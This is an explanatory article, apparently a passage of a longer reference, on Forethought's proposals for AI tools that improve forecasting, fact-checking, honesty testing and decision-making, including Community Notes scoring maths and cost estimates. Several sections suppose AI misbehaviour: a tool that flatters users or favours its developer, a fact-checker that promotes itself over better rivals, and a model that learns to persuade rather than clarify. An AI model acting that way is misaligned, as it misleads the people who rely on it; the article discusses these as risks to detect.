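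Some of the coordination tools could also raise the risk in ways other than helping plotters. Forethought warns that software that makes threats credible could start a race to extort opponents, and that software that makes promises binding could permanently commit humanity to a bad choice. The claim that these applications lower risk therefore applies only to well-chosen ones.

### When a few months matter

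A lot of money is going into AI because there are more opportunities than people to pursue them, so Forethought expects extra effort to speed up almost any application a little. Tools that few customers would pay for or that few people have imagined would probably gain the most, and might arrive many months or even years sooner. Vaintrob adds that models often have an ability for months before anyone turns it into a usable product.

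Here is an invented example of how such a gain could matter. Companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences. On 1 March 2028, a freely available AI model becomes able to disguise a deadly virus so that it passes those checks. Better screening software would catch the disguised orders, and a nonprofit brings that software into use five months early.

| Case | Danger arrives | Screening without the push | Screening with the push | Result |
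|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March 2028 | 1 July 2028 | 1 February 2028 | Protection comes a month before the danger |
| B | 1 March 2028 | 1 December 2028 | 1 July 2028 | Protection comes four months after the danger |

The push is still useful in case B because it shortens the unprotected period from nine months to four. But it changes whether the screening or the danger comes first only if the screening would otherwise have arrived within five months after the danger. If the nonprofit considers every gap from two years early to two years late equally likely, its chance of changing the order is 5/48, or about 10%.

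Faster AI progress could improve those odds. If everything happens four times as fast, the gap can be at most six months either way, and a five-month lead has a 5/12 chance (about 42%) of changing the order. However, the lead might also shrink to a quarter of its length, which would bring the chance back to about 10%. The ordering argument is therefore strongest for work that later AI can't quickly redo. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives similar advice, favouring work that needs human input or experiments on living things.

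A lead can also disappear because private investors put less into an application that philanthropists are already funding, or because a new generation of AI makes a tool obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software. Forethought thinks a short-lived lead can still be worthwhile if it comes at a crucial time or helps people make further progress. Vaintrob imagines treaty negotiators getting much better tools a month early. However, nobody knows in advance which month will be crucial.

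Forethought prefers speeding up good tools to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because it is easier. Stopping a technology means stopping everyone who might build it, whereas a single successful team can create it. Speeding up a technology also provokes less opposition. But a team that wrongly believes its tool is safe can also release it without anyone's permission.

### Four ways to bring a tool forward

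Better learning algorithms would improve nearly every AI application, including the dangerous ones, so Forethought mostly doesn't propose working on them. It suggests four approaches that target useful applications more selectively.

The first is data and task evaluation. A group that wants AI to warn leaders about bad decisions could collect examples of past mistakes. Benchmarks help too, since automatic scoring lets a system practise without human help, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. For forecasting, Vaintrob suggests dated records of obscure events, such as developments in a tiny city, because a model can't easily infer such events from the rest of its training. A model trained to score well on one task may also get better at others, so Forethought would choose measures that cause as little of this spillover as possible.

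Developers can also improve an existing model's performance through scaffolding or extra training for a particular task. Vaintrob cites a late-2023 estimate by the research group Epoch that such improvements could help as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing power in the original training. That estimate covers much older models, so it is a poor guide to the gains possible now. Finnveden warned against building scaffolding that the next model would make pointless, but Forethought would accept that waste if the tool was useful during a critical period or helped produce good data.

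How computing power is allocated matters more as AI takes over research and development. An AI company that assigns a million automated researchers to advertising and a thousand to treaty verification will make more progress on advertising. Forethought therefore wants to persuade company leaders and governments to reserve computing power for protective tools. This is much harder to do alone than building a dataset, because those leaders and governments make the decision.

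The fourth lever is removing barriers to adoption. An official may be unable to use a good tool because it leaks private data, or unwilling to because nobody else in the ministry uses it. A better interface, stronger privacy protections or a trusted brand could help. Vaintrob raises this worry throughout the conversation and would also like to improve the platforms people already use. Vaintrob also suggests that a funder could promise to pay anyone who gets many people to use a fact-checker.

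The best way to speed up a tool's development depends on what is holding it back. Forethought notes that an indirect method may work best. For example, where good data is scarce, a prize for better benchmarks could achieve more than collecting the data.

### Should 30% of the field work on this?

In March 2025, Forethought proposed that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on these applications right away. It thought that more than half could reasonably do so by the time the applications became a big deal.

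Forethought gives several reasons for building useful AI tools early. A person who steers AI labour may get far more done than one who does the research directly. Few people have explored the area, and those who start early will have more time to learn it. Many teams can also build different tools at once, while policy workers often compete for access to the same few decision-makers. Policy work becomes even less promising if AI develops faster than governments can respond.

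These are good reasons for more people to enter the area, but supporting a figure of 30% would also require estimating how quickly the benefit falls as more people join and comparing it with the benefit of the work they would leave. The share is also less radical than it looks, because a safety researcher who spends most of the week automating safety research would count toward it.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the right share was closer to 5%. The reader argued that the market would build most epistemic and coordination tools, because politicians would pay for better predictions and companies for help with mergers. The reader thought people worried about existential risk should concentrate on automating safety research, where they have unusual expertise and companies have less incentive. One of the authors replied that the market might still produce epistemic and coordination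 tools too late, and that by the reader's logic safety research would not need outside help either, since whichever company was winning the AI race would obviously want it. The reader was unsure how much they disagreed, and much of the gap between 5% and 30% may come from what each counted.

### When AI does the development work

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden revised the argument in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published on 1 April 2026 according to Forethought's author page for Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI can design, program and test a new tool, anyone with enough computing power can quickly have a strong one. Forethought therefore expected computing power, trust and ground truth to become the next bottlenecks.

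Later evidence fits this picture. That November, James Tillman wrote in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, that some models now keep improving on a task when given far more computing power than they used on any one task in training. Tillman thinks this is probably easiest in fields such as mathematics, where an AI can check its progress. A rich organisation could therefore buy much better proofs before it could buy much better philosophical advice.

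The revision weakens the claim that one group can act alone. A small nonprofit can build a prototype, but it can't match a large company's computing budget. Forethought recommends getting AI companies, governments and major philanthropists interested early, and starting now on work that happens at human speed, such as collecting people's judgements about wise decisions or recording researchers' internal discussions as training data.

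Forethought's two biggest worries are epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in. Epistemic misalignment happens when a powerful tool steers people away from the truth without their noticing. Its developers may have trained it toward a slightly wrong target, so this can happen even if the tool has no hidden ambitions. If they use another AI to judge its answers, that AI's mistakes can end up in the tool and may grow as each system helps to train the next. In an extreme case, people might hand over the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat conscious ones.

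Trust lock-in is lasting reliance on a tool that doesn't deserve it. Suppose a mediocre fact-checking assistant becomes popular in 2027. When users ask it which fact-checker is best, it recommends itself and criticises its rivals, so hardly anyone tries a much better one that launches in 2028. Forethought considers this kind of commercial accident more likely than a deliberate plot, but worries about both. In another Forethought article from that April, Rose Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt argue that feedback loops could easily make people's epistemics much better or much worse.

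The balance of these dangers depends on the tool:

- Forecasting has fairly good ground truth, and a good track record should help to win users. Forethought favours building models with strict historical cutoffs, the past-casting that Finnveden had asked about. Very long-range forecasts remain hard to check, and a forecaster that everyone trusted could make its own predictions come true.
- With misinformation tracking, the main concern is trust lock-in, because a tool that millions of people rely on to settle disputes has enormous influence. Building a good one has so far taken editorial judgement and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible groups tend to have more of. Automation would let anyone with enough computing power compete.
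- Conceptual research is most exposed to epistemic misalignment, because it has so little ground truth. An AI rewarded for satisfying its users may learn to persuade them instead of clarifying the problem. Forethought suggests looking for training methods, perhaps with AI systems practising against each other, that there is independent reason to think will lead to the truth.

Getting tools into use early is in obvious tension with preventing trust lock-in. Forethought answers that some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway, and that it would be worse if the people most worried about misplaced trust stayed out. This argument is persuasive only if those people build better tools than their competitors, which isn't guaranteed. Forethought also wants outsiders to be able to inspect how tools work and behave. Nonprofits with little computing power could publish tests of other people's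 tools, roughly as CIP does for chatbots with Weval.

### Would better reasoning tools speed up the danger?

A commenter on *AI for AI for Epistemics* raised the familiar objection that an AI can't get better at reasoning about safe subjects without also getting better at reasoning about dangerous ones. The commenter observed that much of research consists of judging what the problem is, what people already know about it and what follows. General improvements to an AI's epistemics could therefore improve its capabilities nearly as much, though the commenter doubted that the trade-off was exactly one to one.

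In case A, the push got the screening software into use on 1 February, a month before the danger. If the same work had also brought the danger forward by two months, to 1 January, the software would have arrived a month after the danger.

Forethought replies that the size of this problem varies by tool. A negotiation assistant has little to do with the core of AI research. It might add to the excitement that attracts investment, but it would also take some talented people away from other AI work, so the net effect is probably tiny. Automated research is different because methods developed for one subject may work in another. Forethought would weigh any resulting acceleration against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

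Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but brings transformative AI forward by a month, and that each month of lost preparation adds 0.3 points. The tool lowers the risk by 0.7 points overall. If it brings transformative AI forward by four months, the lost preparation adds 1.2 points, and the tool raises the risk by 0.2 points overall. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and Forethought acknowledges that people disagree about how harmful an acceleration would be. Two careful people could compare these quantities as Forethought proposes and reach opposite conclusions.

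The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, faced the same objection when it invited applications to build AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. Its *Request for Proposals* recognised that such projects might produce useful training data or encourage developers to chase benchmark scores, both side effects of Forethought's first lever. Coefficient Giving still expected the net effect to be positive, because the sums were modest and the projects would apply models to particular tasks rather than fundamentally improve them. It also thought the tools could make models more transparent and better calibrated, and it tried to avoid rewarding work on autonomous or deceptive abilities.

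Modest funding is only partly reassuring, since a sum too small to speed up AI in general may also be too small to speed up the tools. The grants could still be worthwhile on balance if hardly anyone else is paying for the tools. The call is also not an independent second opinion on Forethought's view, because Coefficient Giving credits Finnveden with substantial input and thanks Cotton-Barratt for helpful discussions.

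### Does this need a theory of philosophy?

*AI for AI for Epistemics* credits Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, with an important version of the worry about epistemic misalignment. Dai thinks people need to solve metaphilosophy, or work out what philosophy is and what makes a philosophical method good. In the comments, Dai asked why the article mentioned the idea once and then dropped it.

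Wei Dai argued that without such a theory, people might get lucky but could never be justifiably confident that AI was answering philosophical questions well. In the past, societies that were good at technology were often good at philosophy too. England, for example, industrialised first and later helped invent analytic philosophy. But that link may not last. China is now highly competitive in technology but, in Wei Dai's view, is not making much philosophical progress, and AI systems' abilities are already far more uneven than people's.

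One of the article's authors answered that people could take many steps that each helped somewhat, without either solving metaphilosophy or relying on luck alone, and that things might turn out fine through a mixture of effort and luck. A full solution seemed extremely difficult, and it might not be enough, because people could have a good theory of philosophy and not care about using it. The author thought that slower AI development, including a global pause, would probably help, but that even a very long pause would not make the risk very low.

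Wei Dai worried that readers would miss how much luck this middle course required. The head of an AI company might read the article, decide that the problem was under control and press ahead. The author compared the article to one on climate change, which can recommend a few measures without implying that they would solve everything. Wei Dai replied that most readers already know roughly how large a problem climate change is, but few know anything about this one, so a sentence or two of warning would be worthwhile. He also expected a good theory to make people care more, as he thought had happened with mathematics and science.

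The request for a warning is easy to grant. It is harder to resolve the disagreement over whether anyone should rely on AI for permanent philosophical decisions before a theory exists to check it. Forethought discussed that question with Wei Dai on its podcast in 2026.

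## Forethought's sketches of tools for checking claims and sources

In December 2025 Forethought sketched five tools for what it calls "collective epistemics." The tools would put context notes across the web, highlight misleading rhetoric, keep track records for public figures, test AI systems for honesty and trace claims to their sources. Forethought's short summary, *AI tools for collective epistemics*, calls the designs "(overly-)specific."

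### Context notes and the rule behind them

The browser card described at the start of this reference extends X's Community Notes, which depend on agreement between contributors with different points of view. X doesn't ask contributors about their politics, so its software infers from their past ratings who tends to disagree with whom.

X originally used a simple supermajority. A note went up if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, so a large enough group of like-minded people could publish whatever they liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the replacement in *Birdwatch*, named after the feature's original title. The software counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

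predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the leniency of this particular rater.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down.
- *i*ₙ is the note's own helpfulness, after allowing for viewpoint and leniency. This number decides whether X shows the note.

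The method is called matrix factorisation because it approximates a huge, mostly empty table of raters and notes using a few numbers for each row and column. The software adjusts all these numbers to make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of the squares of *μ*, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ) + 0.03 × (sum of the squares of *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ)

The penalty on the *i* terms is five times the penalty on the *f* terms, so the software tends to attribute ratings to viewpoint before it attributes them to a note's helpfulness. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if *i*ₙ was at least 0.40 and marked it unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

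In this example with invented numbers, twenty people rate two notes. From earlier ratings, the software has placed 17 of the people at −1 on the line and three at +1. For simplicity, *μ* is 0.4 and nobody is especially lenient or harsh.

| | Helpful ratings from the 17 | Helpful ratings from the 3 | Share of all raters | *f*ₙ | *i*ₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 17 | 0 | 85% | −0.50 | 0.10 | Not shown |
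| Note B | 14 | 3 | 85% | 0.08 | 0.50 | Shown |

Both notes would have passed the old rule. Under the new one, a note's score is roughly the rating the software predicts from someone in the middle of the line, minus *μ*. Note A has 100% approval on one side and none on the other, so its score is 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.1. Note B has 82% approval on one side and 100% on the other, so its score is about 0.91 − 0.4, which the penalties lower slightly to 0.50.

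X has since added more models and checks, but all of them still place viewpoints on a single line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic formula to 212.9 million ratings and found that people also disagree along a second line, which seems to reflect trust in institutions. They looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. X wouldn't publish them under the present rule even if it added the second line to the formula, because their *i*ₙ would still be low.

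The rule also works better on some subjects than others. X published 27.2% of notes about scams but 6.7% of those about immigration. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages, points out that the method favours topics on which people can agree and may neglect claims that are contentious but easy to check. This is a serious limitation for a tool meant to improve political debate.

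Notes are also slow to appear. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites figures showing that they appear on average 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. Forethought's classifier would avoid this delay, but it would predict approval rather than truth. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that large groups may approve of a misleading note that fits what they already believe.

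Determined groups can also game the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, identify a weakness that could help such campaigns. The software treats newcomers as neutral until it has enough of their ratings, and it gives a lot of weight to approval from people who appear neutral. Goyal and colleagues would give more weight to raters whose past ratings tracked the estimated quality of notes. On heavily rated notes, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the existing software's accuracy.

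Ratings would be much scarcer across the whole web. Even on X, notes in Greek receive a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes 7.76% of them, compared with 10.85% overall. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the gap in publication rates disappeared once they adjusted for the number of ratings. A page on a local newspaper's site might get no ratings, so the classifier would make the decision without reader reactions to correct it.

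### Highlighting rhetoric, and what it costs

Community notes mostly deal with serious errors. Forethought would also like software to flag smaller faults in everything a person reads, such as loaded language, selective quotation or a citation that doesn't support the sentence it is attached to. The software would work roughly like this:

1. It splits the text into claims, including claims that the text only implies.
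2. It fetches the relevant passages from cited works, along with other background.
3. Classifiers trained on different kinds of fault look for problems.
4. The software estimates how serious each problem is and how much it matters.
5. It picks the few that are worth showing and leaves out repetitive ones.

Readers would see light underlining for minor faults and coloured highlights for different kinds of manipulation. Hovering over a mark would show a one-line explanation, and readers could hide any category they found annoying. Writers could run the same program on their drafts, like a spell-checker.

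False alarms could ruin such a tool. Suppose someone reads 600 sentences in an hour and 18 are misleading. A program that catches 80% of the misleading sentences and wrongly flags 2% of the others would produce about 14 correct flags and 12 false ones. Readers would also dispute many of the correct flags, since an angry sentence about a massacre may be fair. Forethought's suggested "does the paper actually say that?" button looks more promising, because the reader can compare the claim with the quoted passage.

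The running costs are also much higher than for notes. Forethought assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page, and that the software calls a model five times per sentence and uses 1,000 tokens per call:

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens

Forethought thinks five calls of that length are probably excessive. It estimated that the hour would cost at least $1 at late 2025 prices, and possibly tens or hundreds of dollars, compared with 1 to 10 cents for a note.

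Prices in late 2026 give similar results. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 and $25. The older and weaker Haiku 4.5 cost a tenth as much as Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, according to the *Claude Fable 5 API Pricing Calculator*, which works out to about $1 and $5.

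| | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One note (1,000 tokens of output) | 4 cents | 2.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| One hour of highlighting, if all tokens are output | $120 | $75 | $15 |
| The same hour, if 90% of tokens are input | $33.60 | $21 | $4.20 |
| The all-output hour, shared by 10,000 readers | 1.2 cents each | 0.75 cents each | 0.15 cents each |

Few people would pay $120, or even $15, to have an hour's reading checked. But if 10,000 people read the same pages and the software stores its highlights, each person's share of the $120 is about a cent. Anthropic also charged half price for batch jobs on its previous models, a discount that would suit pages the software can annotate in advance.

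Sharing highlights between readers doesn't reduce the cost of checking private emails, contracts or pages that hardly anyone visits. It also requires everyone to see the same highlights, so adapting them to each reader would lose most of the savings. Checking a draft avoids this problem because the writer pays once (at most about $4 a page with Fable 5.2) and every reader benefits.

Forethought's cost estimate for notes may be a little low, since it includes only output tokens. If Fable 5.2 had to read 10,000 tokens of evidence before writing a note, that would add 8 cents and bring the total to 12 cents, which is still trivial for a post with thousands of readers.

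### Track records for public figures

To rate a person or an organisation, the reliability tracker would collect their public statements, take a dated sample, and sort it into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with later actions. The reader would get a separate rating for each type of statement, with a warning if the record was bad, and could read the individual judgements. The tracker might also show that someone is reliable on one topic but regularly overpromises on another.

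Forethought estimates the cost at anywhere from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. Checking 1,000 statements at 3,000 tokens each would use 3 million tokens, the same as the hour of highlighting, and many readers could reuse the result.

Vague statements are harder to score, even if the tracker averages over the plausible readings as Forethought proposes. If a pundit says that a company "will struggle next year," the tracker might give a 10% weight to bankruptcy, 40% to a loss and 50% to slower growth. If the company then grows more slowly but still makes a profit, the pundit scores 0.5. A rival who plainly predicted a loss scores 0, so the averaging rewards vagueness.

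Forethought expects some gaming of this kind, and worries that trackers will encourage people to be boring or to delete statements that have aged badly. It therefore suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes statements. Deletions are easy to count if the software has saved copies. But whether a claim is interesting is a matter of taste, and scoring it might reward the attention-seeking that the tracker was supposed to discourage.

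When facts are disputed, Forethought's best guess is to let users choose which sources they trust, or to mark the topic as controversial. Letting users choose would make the tool acceptable to more people. But if a senator scores 90% with one set of sources and 30% with another, supporters and opponents will each see what they expected, and the senator will have little reason to change. Marking the topic as controversial is more honest, but it leaves readers without help where they may need it most.

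People with bad ratings will also attack the tracker, set up rival trackers or sue. Forethought recommends publishing the method and making clear that the site only reports what the method produced. Openness should help with trust, because critics can check individual judgements, but it is weaker protection in court. A false statement about a named person can be defamatory even if software wrote it using a published method, and a small nonprofit might not be able to afford to defend a case it would eventually win.

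Forethought suggests starting with a narrow group of keen users, such as people who follow technology pundits online, or finance companies that want to know which firms' announcements to believe. It also suggests measuring how accurately the abstracts of scientific papers represent their results. The finance version has the clearest source of income, but it would do less to make companies honest in public because traders would want to keep the ratings to themselves.

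### Tests of honesty for AI systems

Forethought proposes a public set of tests to show how far people can trust AI models, which more and more people use to get information. The tests would measure what Forethought calls epistemic virtue and produce regular rankings that journalists could easily use. They would cover more than factual accuracy, which may stop being a problem as models improve.

Some of them would be "flip tests." A tester might show a model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a competitor's. If the model gives it 8 out of 10 the first time and 5 the second, it is probably flattering the user. Testers could also swap the names of two AI companies in a dispute to see whether a model favours its developer. Testers don't need to know how good the business plan is to run a flip test, but a model that always gives a score of 8 would pass, even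 if the plan is terrible.

Other tests would score a model's stated probabilities for calibration, or penalize it for hedging so much that it makes no definite claim. The most demanding test is for "pedantic mode," in which a model tries to avoid any statement that a reader could take as false. The test would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model and check each one against sources. For example, a model in this mode might report that a drug lowered blood pressure by an average of five points in a trial of 200 people, rather than that it "works." This standard is stricter than the one in *Truthful AI*, which allowed true but misleading statements.

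Developers could train their models to do well on the tests without making them any more honest. Forethought proposes changing the methods from time to time, and argues that even an imperfect test is better than none. That argument is reasonable if the test catches common faults, but much less reassuring if a company uses a high score to advertise a model that manipulates people in ways nobody had thought to test.

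Forethought accepts that most people will never look at the rankings. It hopes that journalists and other influential people will, and that developers will find it easier to improve qualities they can measure. Developers can make these improvements without public interest in the rankings, but companies still have to want honest models more than engaging ones.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Provenance tracing is the most ambitious of the five designs. A reader who tapped on a claim would see where it came from, including the chain of citations, the original data, the assumptions behind them and a reliability score for each link. This record would be a little like one of Bush's trails, except that software would build it and rate the evidence.

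The software would split documents into small claims and label each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would then trace the citations back, estimate the connections authors left out, and calculate how much trust each claim deserved, taking into account the quality of the sources, conflicts of interest and groups of authors who cite each other in circles. A public database would store the results so other programs could use them and people could endorse or object to individual links.

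Suppose ten news articles say a food supplement improves memory. All ten rely on one press release, which describes a manufacturer-funded study of 24 people. A reader who finds the articles might think the evidence is strong. The trace would show that they all rely on one study and who paid for it.

Forethought recognises that long chains are vulnerable to mistakes. If the software gets each link right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a six-link chain entirely right about 74% of the time. Identifying the links is fairly objective, because a paper either cites another or it doesn't. Deciding how much to trust a source is more subjective, so this design raises the same disputes as the reliability tracker.

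AI models often can't show where an answer came from. Sources are easier to trace with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Forethought would treat answers without sources as weak evidence, and hopes this would encourage developers to make their systems easier to check.

The system would be most useful once it covered a lot of material, which makes it hard to start. Builders would get little feedback on their early decisions, and early users would get little benefit. Forethought proposes starting with parts that are useful on their own, such as a tool that splits documents into claims, or a version of Wikipedia reorganised to show the evidence behind each statement. The other four tools could later become components too. Starting with separate parts is probably the only realistic way to build the system, although each part's builders would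 need a reason to keep it compatible with the rest.

### When lying stops paying

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from the change in incentives, which depends on whether a society settles into a high-honesty or a low-honesty equilibrium, or stable state. It compares these to low and high levels of corruption. In the high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are honest, and people think it worthwhile to investigate a suspicious one. In the low-honesty equilibrium, lying is so common that nobody punishes it seriously, so people keep doing it.

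A simple model shows how both can last. Suppose that 100 politicians each decide every month whether to tell a lie. A politician who lies gains 10 points of support if nobody exposes the lie and loses 40 if somebody does. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the average change in support is 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*, so lying increases support on average only when *p* is below 20%. Fact-checkers can expose ten lies a month, or 25 with better tools.

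| Politicians who lie | Chance of exposure, 10 checks | Average result | Chance of exposure, 25 checks | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | −40 | 100% | −40 |
| 40 | 25% | −2.5 | 62.5% | −21.3 |
| 60 | 16.7% | +1.7 | 41.7% | −10.8 |
| 100 | 10% | +5 | 25% | −2.5 |

With ten checks a month, a politician who lies while everyone else is honest will certainly lose 40 points. But if everyone lies, each gains 5 points on average, and anyone who becomes honest gives that up. With 25 checks, lying loses support even when everybody does it, so honesty is the only equilibrium. A smaller increase, to 18 checks, might achieve nothing, because each politician would still gain a point if everyone lied.

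The model assumes that voters punish lies equally harshly in both states, which contradicts Forethought's description of the dishonest state. If a liar lost only 5 points when exposed, lying would be worthwhile until the chance of exposure reached two-thirds. Tools that only detect lies would then do little good until people started to care about lying.

A field experiment in Italy supports part of the argument. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, the researchers randomly picked one politician from those who had made a false statement the week before, and the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica published a check of one of that politician's false statements. Afterwards, the number of false statements the ten politicians made fell by about a quarter of a standard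 deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks.

But they didn't make more true statements. They said less overall, and a larger share of their statements were impossible to verify. A tracker that gave partial credit for vague claims would give politicians even more reason to be vague. Mattozzi and colleagues also found no improvement among the politicians' party colleagues. Forethought needs a wider effect, in which people become more honest because they expect someone to check them. The experiment couldn't rule that out, since every politician in it already knew that Pagella Politica might check them.

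A rule change at X offers some further evidence that incentives matter. Bertani and colleagues compared contributors' behaviour before and after February 2022, when X began to reward agreement across viewpoints. Their ratings became less divided into two opposing camps, even among people who took part in both periods, although negative ratings became more common. Other changes at X could explain some of this. When independent evaluators judged 160 notes from the two periods, the later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

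These tools only help if people use them. Forethought suggests building them into platforms and browsers, and also selling them as protection against manipulation, the way companies sell antivirus software. Meta's *Community Notes* already requires agreement among contributors who normally disagree, so large platforms will adopt at least the simplest version of these tools. They may be less willing to adopt a tracker that embarrasses their most popular users.

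Forethought also suggests that these tools could help the public through experts who use them. Weather satellites improve forecasts for nearly everyone, though hardly anyone looks at their data. Similarly, journalists with a good reliability tracker could expose more lies even if no voters installed it, though voters would still decide how much to punish politicians for lying.

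## Forethought's sketches of tools for personal decisions and strategic awareness

People with accurate information can still decide badly because they are rushed, angry or looking at the wrong part of the problem. In January 2026, Forethought sketched five personal tools to help with this, which it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder":

- An aligned recommender system picks articles, videos and posts that the user will still be glad to have seen weeks later.
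- A personalised learning system asks what the user wants to learn and why, tests what they already know, and fits short lessons on the gaps into their day.
- A deep briefing does the work of a chief of staff. The software reads the user's relevant emails, looks up precedents, works out who has a stake in the decision, and summarises the best options. The user can change an assumption and run the analysis again.
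- Reflection scaffolding is a coach that mostly lets the user talk. It asks questions, disagrees where that might help, and refers anyone in a crisis to expert help.
- A guardian angel runs in the background and warns the user before a likely mistake.

A second set of sketches, from 10 February, covers three tools for "strategic awareness," which means understanding what is going on in the world and what might happen next.

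### A feed that people don't regret

Most social media feeds show whatever keeps people on the site, because that is what advertisers pay for. Forethought's recommender would work differently:

1. The software collects items from people the user follows, a saved reading list and topics the user has asked about. It pays for access where necessary.
2. It rates each item using the content and other people's reviews.
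3. It builds a model of the user's preferences from what they click on, what they rate as worthwhile a few days later, and when they would rather have been working or asleep. Occasional interviews add detail.
4. It chooses what to show, taking account of requests such as something light, or something challenging.

Here is a simple way to do the ranking, with invented numbers. Ratings run from −5 for deep regret to +5.

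| Item | Chance of opening | Minutes if opened | Later rating | Expected minutes | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity feud | 80% | 12 | −3 | 9.6 | −2.4 |
| Article on local flood defences | 40% | 7 | +3 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| Comedy clip | 70% | 3 | +2 | 2.1 | +1.4 |
| Recorded lecture | 5% | 40 | +4 | 2.0 | +0.2 |

A feed that maximises viewing time puts the feud first, while one that maximises the expected rating puts the comedy clip first and the feud last. The lecture has the highest rating but comes third because this user would hardly ever open it.

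The later ratings are the hardest data to get. Forethought hopes that a few detailed interviews will let a model predict them from data that is easier to collect, such as clicks. To measure success, a developer could give the new feed to half of a group of volunteers, then ask everyone some weeks later whether they were glad of the time they had spent.

Even a good result would be hard to interpret, because months of recommendations also change people's tastes. A feed that slowly turned someone into a conspiracy theorist might get excellent ratings from that person afterwards. Forethought would combine several kinds of data to guard against crude optimisation, but that doesn't settle whether to judge the feed by the user's earlier or later preferences.

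### A warning before the email goes out

Suppose that at 6:40 on a Friday evening, a manager types a furious email to a supplier and copies in 30 colleagues. A guardian angel might work like this:

1. The software reads the draft, the list of recipients, earlier messages and the manager's calendar. It keeps this data on the manager's own device where possible.
2. Some classifiers check for legal, financial, privacy and personal risks. Others look for signs of tiredness, hurry or anger. The draft threatens to cancel a contract, and the manager has been in meetings for nine hours.
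3. The software chooses a response in proportion to the risk. It could do nothing, mark a sentence, ask a question or give a full warning. Here it asks whether all 30 colleagues need to see the email, and offers to rewrite it or hold it until Monday.
4. The manager decides. The tool could also alert a trusted third party, but Forethought makes that feature optional.

A warning is worthwhile when *p* × *h* × *L* exceeds *c*, where *p* is the chance of a mistake, *h* the chance that the warning prevents it, *L* the cost of the mistake and *c* the cost of the interruption. If *L* is $500, *h* is 50% and *c* is $1, the software should warn whenever *p* is above 0.4%. For a $5 mistake, the threshold is 40%. But if false alarms lead people to click past warnings and *h* falls to 5%, the threshold for the $500 mistake rises to 4%. Forethought thinks guardian angels need to be very reliable before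 people will tolerate them. Microsoft describes the same trade-off for tools that prompt people to think, where too much friction frustrates users but too little is easy to ignore.

It is hard to measure how well the warnings work because a manager who holds back an email after a warning never learns what would have happened if they had sent it. A developer could withhold some of the less important warnings at random, then compare how often users regretted their actions with and without a warning.

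### One policy question, three tools

Suppose a country buys nearly all its insulin from one foreign company. Its health ministry is considering a $20 million reserve, and a shortage would cost $200 million. The ministry could use each of Forethought's tools for strategic awareness. The results below are invented.

Ambient superforecasting would make good forecasts as easy to get as search results. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of prediction.) For example, an official might type, "Are we going to run out of insulin?" The software would turn this into questions with checkable answers, such as whether 5% of pharmacies will be out of stock for a week at some point before 2029. It would look up how often similar shortages have happened, search for news and give a probability of 12%. It would also explain that this version of the question would miss a severe shortage in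 one small region.

Scenario planning on tap would explore what might happen under each option. AI models play the company, the foreign government, wholesalers and patients, while a "game master" model judges the consequences of their moves. The software simulates each option 200 times. It finds shortages in 30 runs without the reserve and 8 with it, so the estimated risk falls from 15% to 4%. That saves an expected $22 million, slightly more than the reserve costs. The runs also suggest that the outcome mostly depends on whether the foreign government bans exports.

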